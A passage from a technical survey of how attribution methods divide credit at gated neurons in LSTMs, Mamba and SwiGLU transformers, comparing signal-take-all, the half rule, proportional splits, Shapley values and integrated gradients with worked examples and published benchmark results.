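Spreading the credit evenly over all the steps would put about 15% on the two relevant ones, so the proportional and absolute-value rules barely locate the numbers. Their premise is also doubtful, because doubling one factor and halving the other changes the shares both rules assign without changing the product.

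The second test used an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The researchers removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of credit, and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that removing words at random scores 0, and ranking words by how much the predicted probability changes when each one is blanked out scores 100. For sentences that the network had classified correctly, signal-take-all scored 97, gradient-times-input 66, the proportional rule 15, the absolute-value rule −1 and the equal rule −3. For misclassified sentences, they removed the words with the lowest credit first. Signal-take-all scored 49 on these, and the other three product rules scored between −1 and 11.

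These differences are large, but the LSTM's structure may explain part of the equal rule's failure. A number that enters the memory ten steps before the end passes through one input gate, ten forget gates and one output gate. If each product sends half the credit to its gate, the path that carried the number keeps 1/4,096 of it. In a transformer, a contribution passes through at most one gated neuron per MLP layer and can also bypass the layer through the residual stream. The LSTM results are therefore weak evidence against an equal split in SwiGLU.

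The arithmetic test also left out the kind of input that signal-take-all handles worst. Earlier versions of the task explicitly marked the numbers to add, but Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear how much credit a marker should receive. A marker indicates when the network should store a number, which is information for a gate.

### When a gate carries information

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also reports that the arithmetic results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network may then also use its gates to store the numbers' values.

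Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, had already warned about gates that matter and receive no credit. RUDDER is a method for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and it addresses rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. It trains an LSTM to predict the total reward of an episode and divides that prediction among the steps. In the version that uses relevance propagation, the memory has no forget gate, and the input gate acts as a weight on the signal. If i_t is the input gate at step t and z_t the signal, the signal at step t receives this fraction of the prediction:

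i_t·z_t / (i_1·z_1 + … + i_T·z_T)

The gate affects the size of every share but gets no share itself. To keep this from hiding important inputs, the paper removes the connections from the external input to the gates, so the input directly reaches the memory only through the signal. The gates still receive the outputs of other memory cells. The paper warns that the network may use the gates even though they are assigned no relevance, which "may lead to inconsistencies".

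*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows this with a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line, and coins count only if the agent has already collected a moneybag. All the reward comes at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of states and actions. The LSTM had only an input gate, which received only memory outputs. The trained network stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

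Under signal-take-all, the coins received credit and the moneybag received none, though the coins are worthless without it. Under the equal and proportional rules, the moneybag and the moves that led to it also received credit. A small amount of credit stayed in the gate at the first step. The evidence is a set of individual episodes with no score over many of them, but the mechanism is clear. The moneybag has the same role as component 1 in the example neuron. This design has no forget gates, so the equal rule's credit doesn't shrink at every step as it would in a standard LSTM.

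### From the LSTM to SwiGLU

The Taylor argument depends on the sigmoid never reaching zero. Arras and colleagues note in the same chapter that the result changes with the activation functions, and that a product of two sigmoids suggests a different rule. SiLU(g) is zero at g = 0, so SiLU(g)·u is zero along two lines, g = 0 and u = 0. Which line is nearer depends on whether |g| or |u| is smaller.

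In the example neuron, g = 3 and u = 2, so the nearest zero is at u = 0 and the expansion gives all the credit to the linear branch. If instead g = 2 and u = 3, the nearest zero would be at g = 0 and all the credit would go to the gate branch. The first-order term would then be only 3 of the 5.28 activation, because the SiLU has a slope of 0.5 at zero. The fixed-multiplier SiLU would recover the full amount.

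The choice of branch also depends on an arbitrary scaling of the weights. Doubling a neuron's up-projection weights and halving its output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the example neuron, this raises u from 2 to 4, so the nearest zero is now in the gate branch instead of the linear branch. The nearest zero therefore can't determine which branch should get the credit, because it can differ between two models that behave identically.

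The claim that gates only control information is also weaker for SwiGLU. When g rises from 2 to 6, a sigmoid gate grows by 13%, while SiLU(g) becomes 3.4 times as large. An open SwiGLU gate therefore transmits the size of its input almost as directly as the linear branch does. Unlike a sigmoid gate, a SwiGLU gate can also reverse the sign of the value u. With g = −1 and u = 2, for example, the activation is −0.54.

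In a standard LSTM, the gates and the signal read the same input, so RUDDER removes some of the connections. That isn't an option for a trained transformer, where the gate and up projections both read the whole residual stream. In the double-checking neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found, both branches seem to detect the same concept, so there is little reason to call one of them the signal.

Freezing the gate is still reasonable when the gate acts as a switch. If two prompts differ only in the word that a neuron passes on, the frozen-gate credits account for almost all of the difference.

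Whole-model comparisons don't yet show whether signal-take-all suits gated transformers. Arras and colleagues (2025) tested relevance propagation with frozen attention patterns against AttnLRP, a variant that splits credit equally at products. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in sentences with a distracting noun of the other number. Each method's score is the fraction of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most credit.

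| Model | Frozen attention patterns | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP has its largest advantage on the Llama models, the only ones with gated neurons. But the gap can't be attributed to the MLP gates, because AttnLRP also does better on BERT, which has none, and the two methods treat attention differently. The researchers say they don't yet understand why the results vary so much between model families.

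### Uses in language models

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes the gates to write an entire language model as a linear map for one prompt. The method freezes the normalisation divisors, the attention patterns and the output of the SiLU, but lets the up projection vary with the input. In the many open models without bias terms, every remaining operation is then linear. The gradient of the final vector with respect to each token's embedding is a matrix. Multiplying each matrix by its embedding and adding the results reproduces the final vector.

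Golden tested this on models of up to 70 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The relative error was about one in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. Ordinary gradients did not reproduce the output. The map is valid only for the exact prompt that produced it.

Accurate reconstruction is a good check on the implementation, but it is not evidence for freezing the gate rather than the linear branch. Freezing the linear branch and using the fixed-multiplier SiLU would reproduce the output just as well, with different matrices. In the example neuron, one map is 2.86u and the other is 1.91g, and both give 5.72.

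For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions dominate each matrix, and that the main output directions correspond to candidate next words such as "most" and "one". These directions describe what the linear branches carried through the gates that this prompt opened. The words that opened the gates also influenced the entries of the matrices, but the map does not attribute that influence to them.

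*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention patterns and each neuron's whole activation h, not just the gate. It splits each token's vector into components, for instance one for each input token, and carries them forward through the model. Because h is constant, a separate rule has to divide it among the components. DePass computes each component's reading at the neuron and applies a softmax to the readings, which gives positive shares that sum to 1. Each component is credited with its share of h, so the credits sum to h whatever the readings are.

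The equations in the paper describe an ungated neuron, which has a single reading. A gated neuron has a gate reading and a linear reading, and which one's contributions go into the softmax matters as much as which branch is frozen. In the example neuron, a softmax over the gate contributions gives the three components 3.80, 0.51 and 1.40, while a softmax over the linear contributions gives them 0.27, 5.35 and 0.10.

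The softmax also has side effects that a frozen gate doesn't. Component 3 receives positive credit even though it contributes −1 to the linear reading. A component that contributes nothing still gets a share, so the result depends on how finely the researcher divides the input. When the softmax is applied to the linear contributions, component 2 receives 94% of the activation, but adding 97 components that contribute nothing would cut its share to 17%. Hong and colleagues compare the softmax with other normalisations in an appendix.

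DePass performs well as a complete method. Hong and colleagues gave models a question together with false information and trained a classifier to detect untruthful internal states. They used DePass to find and mask the input tokens that contributed most to those states. On a set of factual statements, the false information cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking with DePass restored it to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% for an earlier method that masks tokens based on their own internal states. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, DePass did better than the earlier method on the four Llama models and worse on the two Qwen models. These results don't isolate the effect of DePass's rule for neurons, because information moves between tokens only through attention, which DePass handles with the standard freezing.

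Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, also had to choose a branch, but they wanted only to find the neurons that matter for a particular question, not to trace the credit further back. To score a neuron, they raise one of its factors, either the linear value u or the gate value SiLU(g), from zero to its actual value in 16 steps, average the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that factor, and multiply the average by the factor's value. They chose u because it identified better neurons in Llama-2-7B.

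The method found 12 to 17 neurons per question on average, after a further step that discounts neurons shared by many questions. On a set of factual questions in six languages, doubling the linear values of these neurons changed the probability of the correct answer 41 times as much as for unrelated questions. The ratio was 6.7 for an adapted version of an earlier method.

The preference for the linear value is weak evidence for freezing the gate, because the two scores should be the same. Raising u from zero with the gate fixed takes the activation from 0 to h in equal steps, and so does raising SiLU(g) from zero with u fixed. In both cases, the factor's gradient times its full value equals h times the gradient with respect to the activation at every step. Any difference in the scores must come from the implementation, for example from applying the gradient of one factor to the value of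 the other. The choice of branch matters only when the credit continues to the upstream components, because the a_i and the b_i divide it differently.

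## Splitting the credit equally

Freezing the gate gives all the credit for a product to the linear branch, and freezing the linear branch gives all of it to the gate branch. The half rule gives each branch half. With the fixed-multiplier SiLU, this means

credit of component i = ½·σ(g)·u·a_i + ½·σ(g)·g·b_i

In the example neuron, the three components receive 1.91, 4.29 and −0.48, which sum to the activation of 5.72.

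The half rule splits each mixed term in the expanded product evenly between the two components that supply its factors, and gives a term with a single source entirely to that source. Component 1 gets half of the 6 it shares with component 2 and half of the −2 it shares with component 3, for a total of 2. Component 2 gets half of the 6 and half of the 3 it shares with component 3, for a total of 4.5. Component 3 gets half of the −2, half of the 3 and all of its own −1, for a total of −0.5. Multiplying these totals by σ(3), about 0.953, gives the credits.

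These credits are shares of the activation, so they don't estimate the effect of removing a component. Removing component 1 lowers the activation by 4.25, more than twice its share. The share and the removal effect are equal when one component supplies both readings, because any rule that conserves credit then gives that component the whole activation.

### Two derivations

Arora and colleagues derive the half rule in two ways, both starting from a neuron with σ(g) frozen. The first derivation uses the product rule. With the normalisation divisor folded into the weights, the steps for one neuron are as follows.

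1. The activation is h(x) = σ(g)·(w_gate·x)·(w_up·x), where σ(g) is a constant.
2. Its gradient with respect to x is σ(g)·[u·w_gate + g·w_up].
3. The dot product of this gradient with x is σ(g)·[u·g + g·u], which is 2h.
4. Halving the gradient makes the total h.

The second derivation uses Euler's theorem. Scaling x by α scales both readings, so h(αx) = α²·h(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives

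x·∇h(αx) = 2α·h(x)

and setting α to 1 gives x·∇h(x) = 2h(x), the same doubling as before. The derivation fails if either projection has a bias term, since a constant doesn't scale with x.

The halving has to happen at every gated neuron. Dividing the final scores by a constant can't correct the doubling, because paths that bypass the gated layers through the residual stream aren't doubled.

### Implementation

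The half rule needs one more line of code than the fixed-multiplier SiLU:

```
m = stop(sigmoid(g))          # fixed-multiplier SiLU
p = m * g * u                 # equal to SiLU(g) * u
h = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * stop(p)   # half live, half frozen
```

The last line leaves the value of the activation unchanged, but only the live half passes a gradient back. Without the first line, the credits would sum to 1.07 times the activation at g = 3, 0.63 times at g = −1 and −0.43 times at g = −3. The pseudocode of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computes the multiplier as SiLU(g) / g. This equals the sigmoid of g but is undefined at g = 0, so computing the sigmoid directly is safer.

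Within a single neuron, every component's credit is exactly half of its fixed-multiplier gradient, so the components keep the same ranking and signs. Component 3 still appears as a suppressor, even though removing it lowers the activation. The half rule changes a circuit graph by changing the relative weight of paths that cross different numbers of products.

### Weights other than one half

Unequal splits also satisfy conservation. If the gate branch receives any fraction μ_gate of the credit and the linear branch receives the rest, μ_up, the total is still h.

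Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Path Attribution*, the first release of what became *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make these weights explicit. Their method starts from a target vector t, the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the predicted word, and carries it backwards through the layers. For a neuron with output vector d, the number λ = d·t gives the increase in the score per unit of activation. The neuron then sends back one vector for each branch:

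t_up = λ·SiLU(g)·w_up / r

t_gate = λ·(SiLU(g)/g)·u·w_gate / r

The target vector below the layer is t plus the sum of μ_up·t_up + μ_gate·t_gate over all neurons. The t term accounts for the path that bypasses the layer. Component i's score is the dot product of the target vector with c_i, the vector that the component writes. With λ = 1, the dot product of c_i with t_up is SiLU(g)·b_i, the frozen-gate credit, and the dot product of c_i with t_gate is σ(g)·u·a_i, the frozen-linear credit.

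The main text of *Dual Path Attribution* omits the factor u from the second formula, but the derivation in the appendix includes it, and conservation requires it. Without u, the gate branch of the example neuron would pass back 2.86 instead of 5.72 before weighting.

In the example neuron, the weights have a large effect:

| μ_gate | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gate frozen) | 0 | 8.57 | −2.86 |
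| 0.2 | 0.76 | 6.86 | −1.91 |
| 0.5 (half rule) | 1.91 | 4.29 | −0.48 |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| 1 (linear branch frozen) | 3.81 | 0 | 1.91 |

Every row sums to 5.72. Component 3 changes from a suppressor to a supporter at μ_gate = 0.6, close to the equal split. Weights of 2 and −1, or different weights for each neuron, would also conserve the total. Jantsch and colleagues use one half by default as a compromise, because scoring input tokens and scoring internal components worked best with different weights.

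The argument for giving each factor half the credit comes from symmetry. The activation is the product of SiLU(g) and u, so swapping the values of the two factors leaves it unchanged. If the values are equal, nothing in the formula distinguishes the factors, so they should receive equal credit.

If the factors differ, rescaling the up-projection weights and the output vector can make them equal without changing the model's behaviour. In the example neuron, multiplying the up-projection weights by 1.43 raises u from 2 to 2.86, the value of SiLU(g). The branches should then share the credit equally. If credit doesn't depend on an arbitrary scaling of the weights, the same split should apply before the rescaling. Shapley values, a method from game theory, give this split from more general requirements.

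This argument concerns the arithmetic of the neuron, not its function, so it doesn't rule out freezing a gate that acts as a switch.

An equal split also depends on how the researcher counts the factors. In attention, Jantsch and colleagues give half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine the attention weights. This amounts to applying the half rule twice, first to the product of attention weight and value, then to the product of query and key inside the weight. A three-way equal split would give each a third.

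A gated neuron raises the same issue because σ(g)·g·u has three factors, two of them in the gate branch. Splitting the credit equally among all three would set μ_gate to 2/3 and give component 3 a positive credit of 0.32. The half rule avoids this by freezing σ(g), so σ(g) receives no credit.

### Splits that depend on the size of the factors

The proportional and absolute-value rules from the LSTM tests set the weights by the sizes of the two factors, which are SiLU(g) and u in a gated neuron. Arras and colleagues trace the proportional rule to *RUDDER* and to a 2017 paper by Ding and co-authors, who used it to explain machine translation.

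In the example neuron both factors are positive, so the two rules agree. They give the gate branch 59% of the credit, and the components receive 2.24, 3.53 and −0.06. This is fairly close to the equal split only because the two factors have similar sizes. Making the up-projection weights ten times as large and the output vector a tenth as large would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but the gate branch would get only 12.5% of the credit. In the original units, the components would receive 0.48, 7.50 and −2.26.

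Both rules give more credit to the larger factor, but a 1% increase in either factor raises the product by 1%, whatever their sizes. If the gate value is 0.01 and the linear reading is 100, the absolute-value rule assigns 99.99% of the credit to the linear branch, even though doubling either value would double the product. Dividing credit by size is reasonable for a sum, where the larger term accounts for more of the total.

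The proportional rule can also assign very large credits when the factors have opposite signs. If u were −2 in the example neuron, the activation would be −5.72 and the rule's divisor, SiLU(g) + u, would be 2.86 − 2 = 0.86. The gate branch would receive −19.04 and the linear branch +13.33. These sum correctly, but each is more than twice the size of the activation, and they grow without limit as u approaches −2.86. Arras and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which prevents division by zero but still allows very large credits. Opposite signs are common because the linear reading in SwiGLU can take either sign. The absolute-value rule keeps both shares between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the scaling of the weights.

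Some evidence supports the absolute-value rule where both factors have fixed ranges. Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023), in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, trained a network to recognise patients with severe disability from brain scans. The network multiplies a tanh signal by a sigmoid gate to set the weight of each type of scan. They argued that giving the signal all the credit ignores the gate's contribution, so they divided the credit between the two by absolute size.

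To test the result, they inverted the scan values in the regions with the most credit. Once these regions covered the top 40% of positive credit values, their approach reduced the network's classification performance more than the same approach with signal-take-all did. They didn't test an equal split.

Lu and colleagues measured the size of each factor after its activation function. They reasoned that the values before activation have no bounds, so their sizes can't properly reflect their contributions. Neither factor of a SwiGLU neuron has an upper bound, so the same reasoning counts against using the absolute-value rule for SwiGLU neurons.

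### From LSTMs to circuit tracing

Arras and colleagues credit the half rule to *RUDDER*. They also criticise an earlier comparison of explanation methods for passing ordinary gradients through the products in a recurrent network. This breaks conservation, so they considered the comparison's results for recurrent networks inconclusive. The half rule restored conservation but did badly in their own LSTM tests, where long chains of gates took credit away from the signal.

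Arras and colleagues (2025) note that early implementations of relevance propagation for transformers used special rules only inside attention blocks and did not redistribute credit through the MLP blocks. These implementations therefore didn't need a rule for gated neurons. AttnLRP extended relevance propagation to the rest of the transformer in 2024. Its uniform rule gives each of the N factors in a product 1/N of the credit, which is the half rule when N is 2. AttnLRP also applies this rule to the product of attention weights and values, so half the credit in an attention head goes to the computation that set the weights.

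*MambaLRP* directly compares the rules at a gate. In each Mamba block, a SiLU gate multiplies the output of a state-space component, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested three treatments of this product, using the language model on film reviews and the vision model on photographs. They masked the inputs in order of credit, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and tracked the predicted class's score. The measure is the difference between the areas under the two curves, so a higher number means a better ranking.

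| Treatment of the gate | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction, so credit doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Conservation alone can't explain this order, because freezing the gate conserves credit yet did worse than leaving the doubling in place. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it better preserves the direction of the gradient. Halving shrinks the gradient at the product but keeps its direction, whereas freezing the gate removes one of its two parts. The half rule presumably does better than the uncorrected gradient because it better balances paths that cross a gate with paths that bypass it.

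The gate rule mattered more than the SiLU rule. Removing just the SiLU rule lowered the scores only to 1.943 and 4.618. This fits the arithmetic for open gates, where the SiLU's curve adds a small error and the product adds a factor of 2.

These differences may not be the same size in SwiGLU, where both branches take the same vector as input. In Mamba, the two factors have different roles, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test freezing the state-space output because they expected that to lose information from distant tokens. The experiment also used only one small language model and one vision model.

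Relevance patching, or RelP, brought the half rule into circuit tracing. Jafari and colleagues keep the formula of attribution patching but replace its gradient with a propagation coefficient:

estimated effect = (patched value − current value) · propagation coefficient

The coefficient comes from a backward pass that uses these rules:

| Operation | Name of rule | Treatment in the backward pass |
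|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LN-rule | Freeze the divisor |
| GELU or SiLU | Identity rule | Freeze the multiplier, Φ(x) or σ(x) |
| Linear layer | 0-rule, ε-rule or γ-rule | Ordinary gradient, or a variant of it |
| Attention | AH-rule | Freeze the attention pattern |
| Multiplicative gate | Half rule | Keep half the product live and freeze the other half |

For linear layers, the 0-rule is the same as gradient-times-input. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the divisor, which reduces noise by damping the credit that passes through readings close to zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

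RelP divides credit equally between the two factors of the MLP's product, but in attention it freezes the weights, so the values receive all the credit. An equal split is harder in attention because credit that reaches the weights must then pass through the softmax. As Jantsch and colleagues point out, softmax outputs are not zero when all the inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from any input. Their approximation for the softmax step loses some credit in every layer.

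RelP uses only the other four rules on models without gated neurons, such as GPT-2, so its results on those models don't test the half rule. Arora and colleagues developed RelP concurrently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the edges between them. They work with Llama 3.1, where every path through an MLP layer crosses a gate.

### Differences between two runs

Both derivations multiply the gradient by the whole input, which amounts to using zero as the baseline. RelP instead multiplies its coefficients by the difference between two runs, and the half rule doesn't conserve that difference.

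In the earlier two-run example, the gate value falls from 2 to 0.5 and the linear reading from 3 to 1, so the activation changes by −5.5. From the clean run, the half rule estimates

½ · [3·(−1.5) + 2·(−2)] = −4.25

The plain gradient gives −8.5, which overestimates the magnitude by 3, while halving it to −4.25 underestimates the magnitude by 1.25. RelP also freezes the sigmoid and measures the change in g rather than in the gate value, so its estimate is about −4.00.

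For a product, the average of the plain gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs is exact, so the half-rule estimates from the two runs add up to the full change. The missing 1.25 is the size of the corrupted run's half-rule estimate. With a zero baseline, both factors are zero in the corrupted run, so its estimate is zero and the clean run's estimate is already complete. When the baseline is another prompt, the corrupted run's estimate usually isn't zero, and a method that uses only the clean run omits it.

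The error is larger when only the linear reading changes. The plain gradient then gives the correct fall of 4, but the half rule gives a fall of 2. This can easily happen with prompt pairs that differ in a single feature, which are otherwise good experimental design. The underestimate also distorts comparisons within the circuit graph, because a path that bypasses the neuron keeps its full credit.

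Arora and colleagues use both kinds of score. For the question about Dallas, they multiply each neuron's activation by its coefficient, which is the zero-baseline case that their proof covers. In some of their experiments on choosing between singular and plural verbs, they use pairs of sentences and multiply the coefficient by the difference in activation. For these pairs, the half rule no longer guarantees that the credits sum to the difference between the two outputs.

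## Shapley values and integrated gradients on a product

The half rule accounts for the whole activation when the baseline is zero, but not when the baseline is another prompt. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing joint earnings, fully divides the change in activation between any two runs. With a zero baseline, it reduces to the half rule. Integrated gradients uses calculus to get the same result, as long as the SiLU's multiplier stays frozen.

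### Orders of arrival

In a cooperative game, every group S of players can earn some amount v(S), and the players have to divide what they earn all together. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure:

1. The players arrive one at a time, in random order.
2. Each player receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which its arrival raises the earnings of those already present.
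3. The Shapley value of a player is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders.

For n players this gives

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include player i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

According to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), this is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

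- Efficiency: the credits add up to everything the players earn together. This is completeness under another name.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, so are its credits.
- Nullity, or dummy: a player who never changes the earnings gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who are interchangeable in the game get equal credit.

To apply this to a neuron, a researcher has to define what it means for a player to be absent. The simplest choice is to set an absent player to its baseline value, a method Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley.

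In the two-run example, the gate value s is 2 and the linear reading u is 3 on the clean prompt, while s is 0.5 and u is 1 on the corrupted prompt. The activation therefore rises from 0.5 on the corrupted prompt to 6 on the clean one. With the two branches as players, there are only two orders in which to switch them from their corrupted values to their clean ones.

| Order | Credit of the gate value | Credit of the linear reading |
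|---|---|---|
| Gate value first | 1.5·1 = 1.5 | 2·2 = 4 |
| Linear reading first | 1.5·3 = 4.5 | 0.5·2 = 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Every row adds up to 5.5. Using a single order means holding each branch fixed at its value from one run while the other changes. If the gate value changes first, its change is multiplied by the corrupted linear reading of 1, and the change in the linear reading is then multiplied by the clean gate value of 2.

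Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the average as a formula. With primes for the baseline run, it is

credit of the gate value = (s − s')·(u + u')/2

credit of the linear reading = (u − u')·(s + s')/2

The Shapley value multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's values in the two runs. If only the linear reading changes, it receives the full change in the product and the gate receives nothing. For each branch, the half-rule estimates from the two runs add up to the Shapley value, which gives 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 for the gate and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the linear reading.

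Sun and Sundararajan point out that investment analysts face the same problem. A portfolio's return is the sum, over asset classes, of the amount in each class times the return within it. The standard analysis has a term for the change in each factor and a leftover term for the product of the two changes. Sun and Sundararajan say the leftover term is needed for completeness but gives no insight. At a gated neuron, it is the cross term Δs·Δu, which attribution patching drops and the Shapley value splits equally between the two factors.

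### The half rule as a Shapley value

A circuit graph needs credits for upstream components, so those components are now the players. The baseline is zero, and σ(g) stays frozen at its value in the actual run.

1. A group S of components produces v(S) = σ(g)·A·B, where A is the sum of its a_j and B is the sum of its b_j.
2. If component i joins the group, the value rises by σ(g)·(a_i·B + b_i·A + a_i·b_i).
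3. In a random order, every other component is equally likely to arrive before i or after it. On average, B is therefore (u − b_i)/2 and A is (g − a_i)/2.
4. Substituting these averages gives σ(g)·[a_i·(u − b_i)/2 + b_i·(g − a_i)/2 + a_i·b_i].
5. The terms in a_i·b_i cancel, which leaves σ(g)·(a_i·u + b_i·g)/2.

This is the half rule. One backward pass computes the formula, so we don't have to go through all 1,000! orders of arrival for a neuron that reads from 1,000 components.

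The example neuron has only six orders. Leaving out the constant σ(3), its components contribute as follows.

| Order | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 9 | −3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −2 | 9 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the averages by 0.953 gives the half-rule credits of 1.91, 4.29 and −0.48. Removing a component undoes the contribution it makes when added last, which in the table is 4 for component 1, 9 for component 2 and 0 for component 3. The Shapley value averages this contribution with those the component makes when fewer of the others are present. Component 3 is a suppressor because its contribution is negative when it is added before component 2, where it lowers a linear reading that has nothing positive in it yet.

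Integrated gradients replaces the orders with a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues define the credit of input i as

(x_i − x_i') · ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from the baseline to their actual values, and each input's credit is its total change times its average gradient along the way. At the neuron, every contribution grows from zero in proportion to α, so at α both readings are α times their full size. Component i's total change times its gradient at that point is σ(g)·α·(a_i·u + b_i·g). The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, which gives the half rule again.

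Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting each player into many small pieces that arrive in random order. With enough pieces, all the players enter at about the same rate in nearly every order, so the path is close to the straight line. On most functions the two methods give different credits. Sun and Sundararajan prove that they agree for every pair of start and end points only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additively separable part. In a multilinear function, no variable has a power higher than one in any term, and an additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each. The neuron with σ(g) frozen has this form. If t_i scales component i from 0 to 1, the mixed terms contain products such as t_1·t_2 and are multilinear, while component i's own term contains t_i² and no other variable.

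### What the axioms rule out

Sun and Sundararajan also prove that only one attribution method for multilinear functions satisfies a short list of requirements. Most of the rules for dividing a product among its factors break one of them.

- Completeness rules out plain gradients, which give out about twice the activation at an open gate.
- Dummy rules out a softmax over contributions, because components that contribute nothing would still get a share.
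- Additivity, which is linearity for plain sums, means that splitting a function into two added parts doesn't change anyone's credit.
- Conditional nonnegativity applies to a variable that has risen, in a function that never falls as that variable rises. Its credit can't be negative. This rules out branch weights such as 2 and −1.
- Affine scale invariance means that the units and the zero point of a variable don't matter, provided that the baseline moves with them. The proportional and absolute-value rules fail here, since rescaling the up projection changes their shares.
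- Anonymity means that relabelling the variables doesn't change the credits. It rules out freezing one branch, as well as fixed weights such as 0.2 and 0.8.

Without anonymity, the axioms on the list allow any weighted average over orders of arrival. With a zero baseline, whichever branch arrives last receives the whole activation, so μ_gate, the gate's fraction of the credit, is the weight on the order in which the gate comes last. The other axioms therefore allow exactly the family of weights that Jantsch and colleagues use, restricted to values between 0 and 1, and only anonymity requires the weights to be equal. If scale invariance is also dropped, the weights may depend on the values of the factors, which allows the absolute-value rule again.

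### The curve of the SiLU

SiLU(g)·u is not multilinear in g and u, so the agreement ends when the sigmoid is free to move. Integrated gradients along a straight line in g and u gives the linear branch this fraction of the activation:

fraction = ∫ SiLU(αg) dα / SiLU(g), for α from 0 to 1

The fraction doesn't depend on u.

| g | Linear branch | Gate branch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48% | 52% |
| 3 | 45% | 55% |
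| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| −1 | 63% | 37% |
| −2 | 92% | 8% |
| −3 | 147% | −47% |

For positive g, the SiLU's slope is shallow at first, so the gate value lags behind the linear reading. As in the Shapley orders, the factor that arrives later gets more of the credit. At g = −2, the gate value arrives early instead. It falls from zero to its minimum of about −0.28, then rises to −0.24. Its average along the path is −0.22, or 92% of its final value. Below about g = −2.2, the average is larger in magnitude than the final value, and the gate's share of the credit becomes negative.

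A Shapley value with the two branches as players gives 50% to each at every g. It evaluates the neuron only with each branch fully present or fully absent, so the shape of SiLU between those endpoints doesn't affect the result. Integrated gradients would also give 50% to each along a straight line in SiLU(g) and u, because the neuron is the product of those two quantities. A straight line in g and u is a curved path in SiLU(g) and u, so the percentages depend on whether the researcher interpolates g or SiLU(g).

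With the three upstream components as players, the example neuron gives:

| Method | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.91 | 4.29 | −0.48 |
| Shapley value, true SiLU | 1.94 | 4.10 | −0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, true SiLU | 2.09 | 3.87 | −0.25 |

Before rounding, each row adds up to 5.72. Component 3 remains a suppressor throughout. The differences are modest at an open gate. They would be much larger relative to the activation at a nearly closed gate, but the activation is small there.

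The two methods also differ in how they divide credit within the gate branch. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the a_i, so component 1 gets twice as much as component 3. The Shapley value does not do this on a curved function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x_1 + x_2)^3 at x_1 = 5 and x_2 = 1, where integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, and the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. They find the proportional result "a bit more principled". They also use proportionality as one of the axioms that single out integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley follows instead from a requirement that a variable's credit should not fall as its value rises, if the function is increasing in that variable.

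They need such extra axioms because infinitely many methods satisfy the original four when the variables are continuous. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They provide four new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients.

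### The choice of baseline

Moving the baseline moves the shares, even for a pure product. In the two-run example the gate gets 55% of the change, although from zero it would get 50%. The proof for components carries over. If component i's contributions change by Δa_i and Δb_i between the runs, its credit is

σ(g)·[Δa_i·(u + u')/2 + Δb_i·(g + g')/2]

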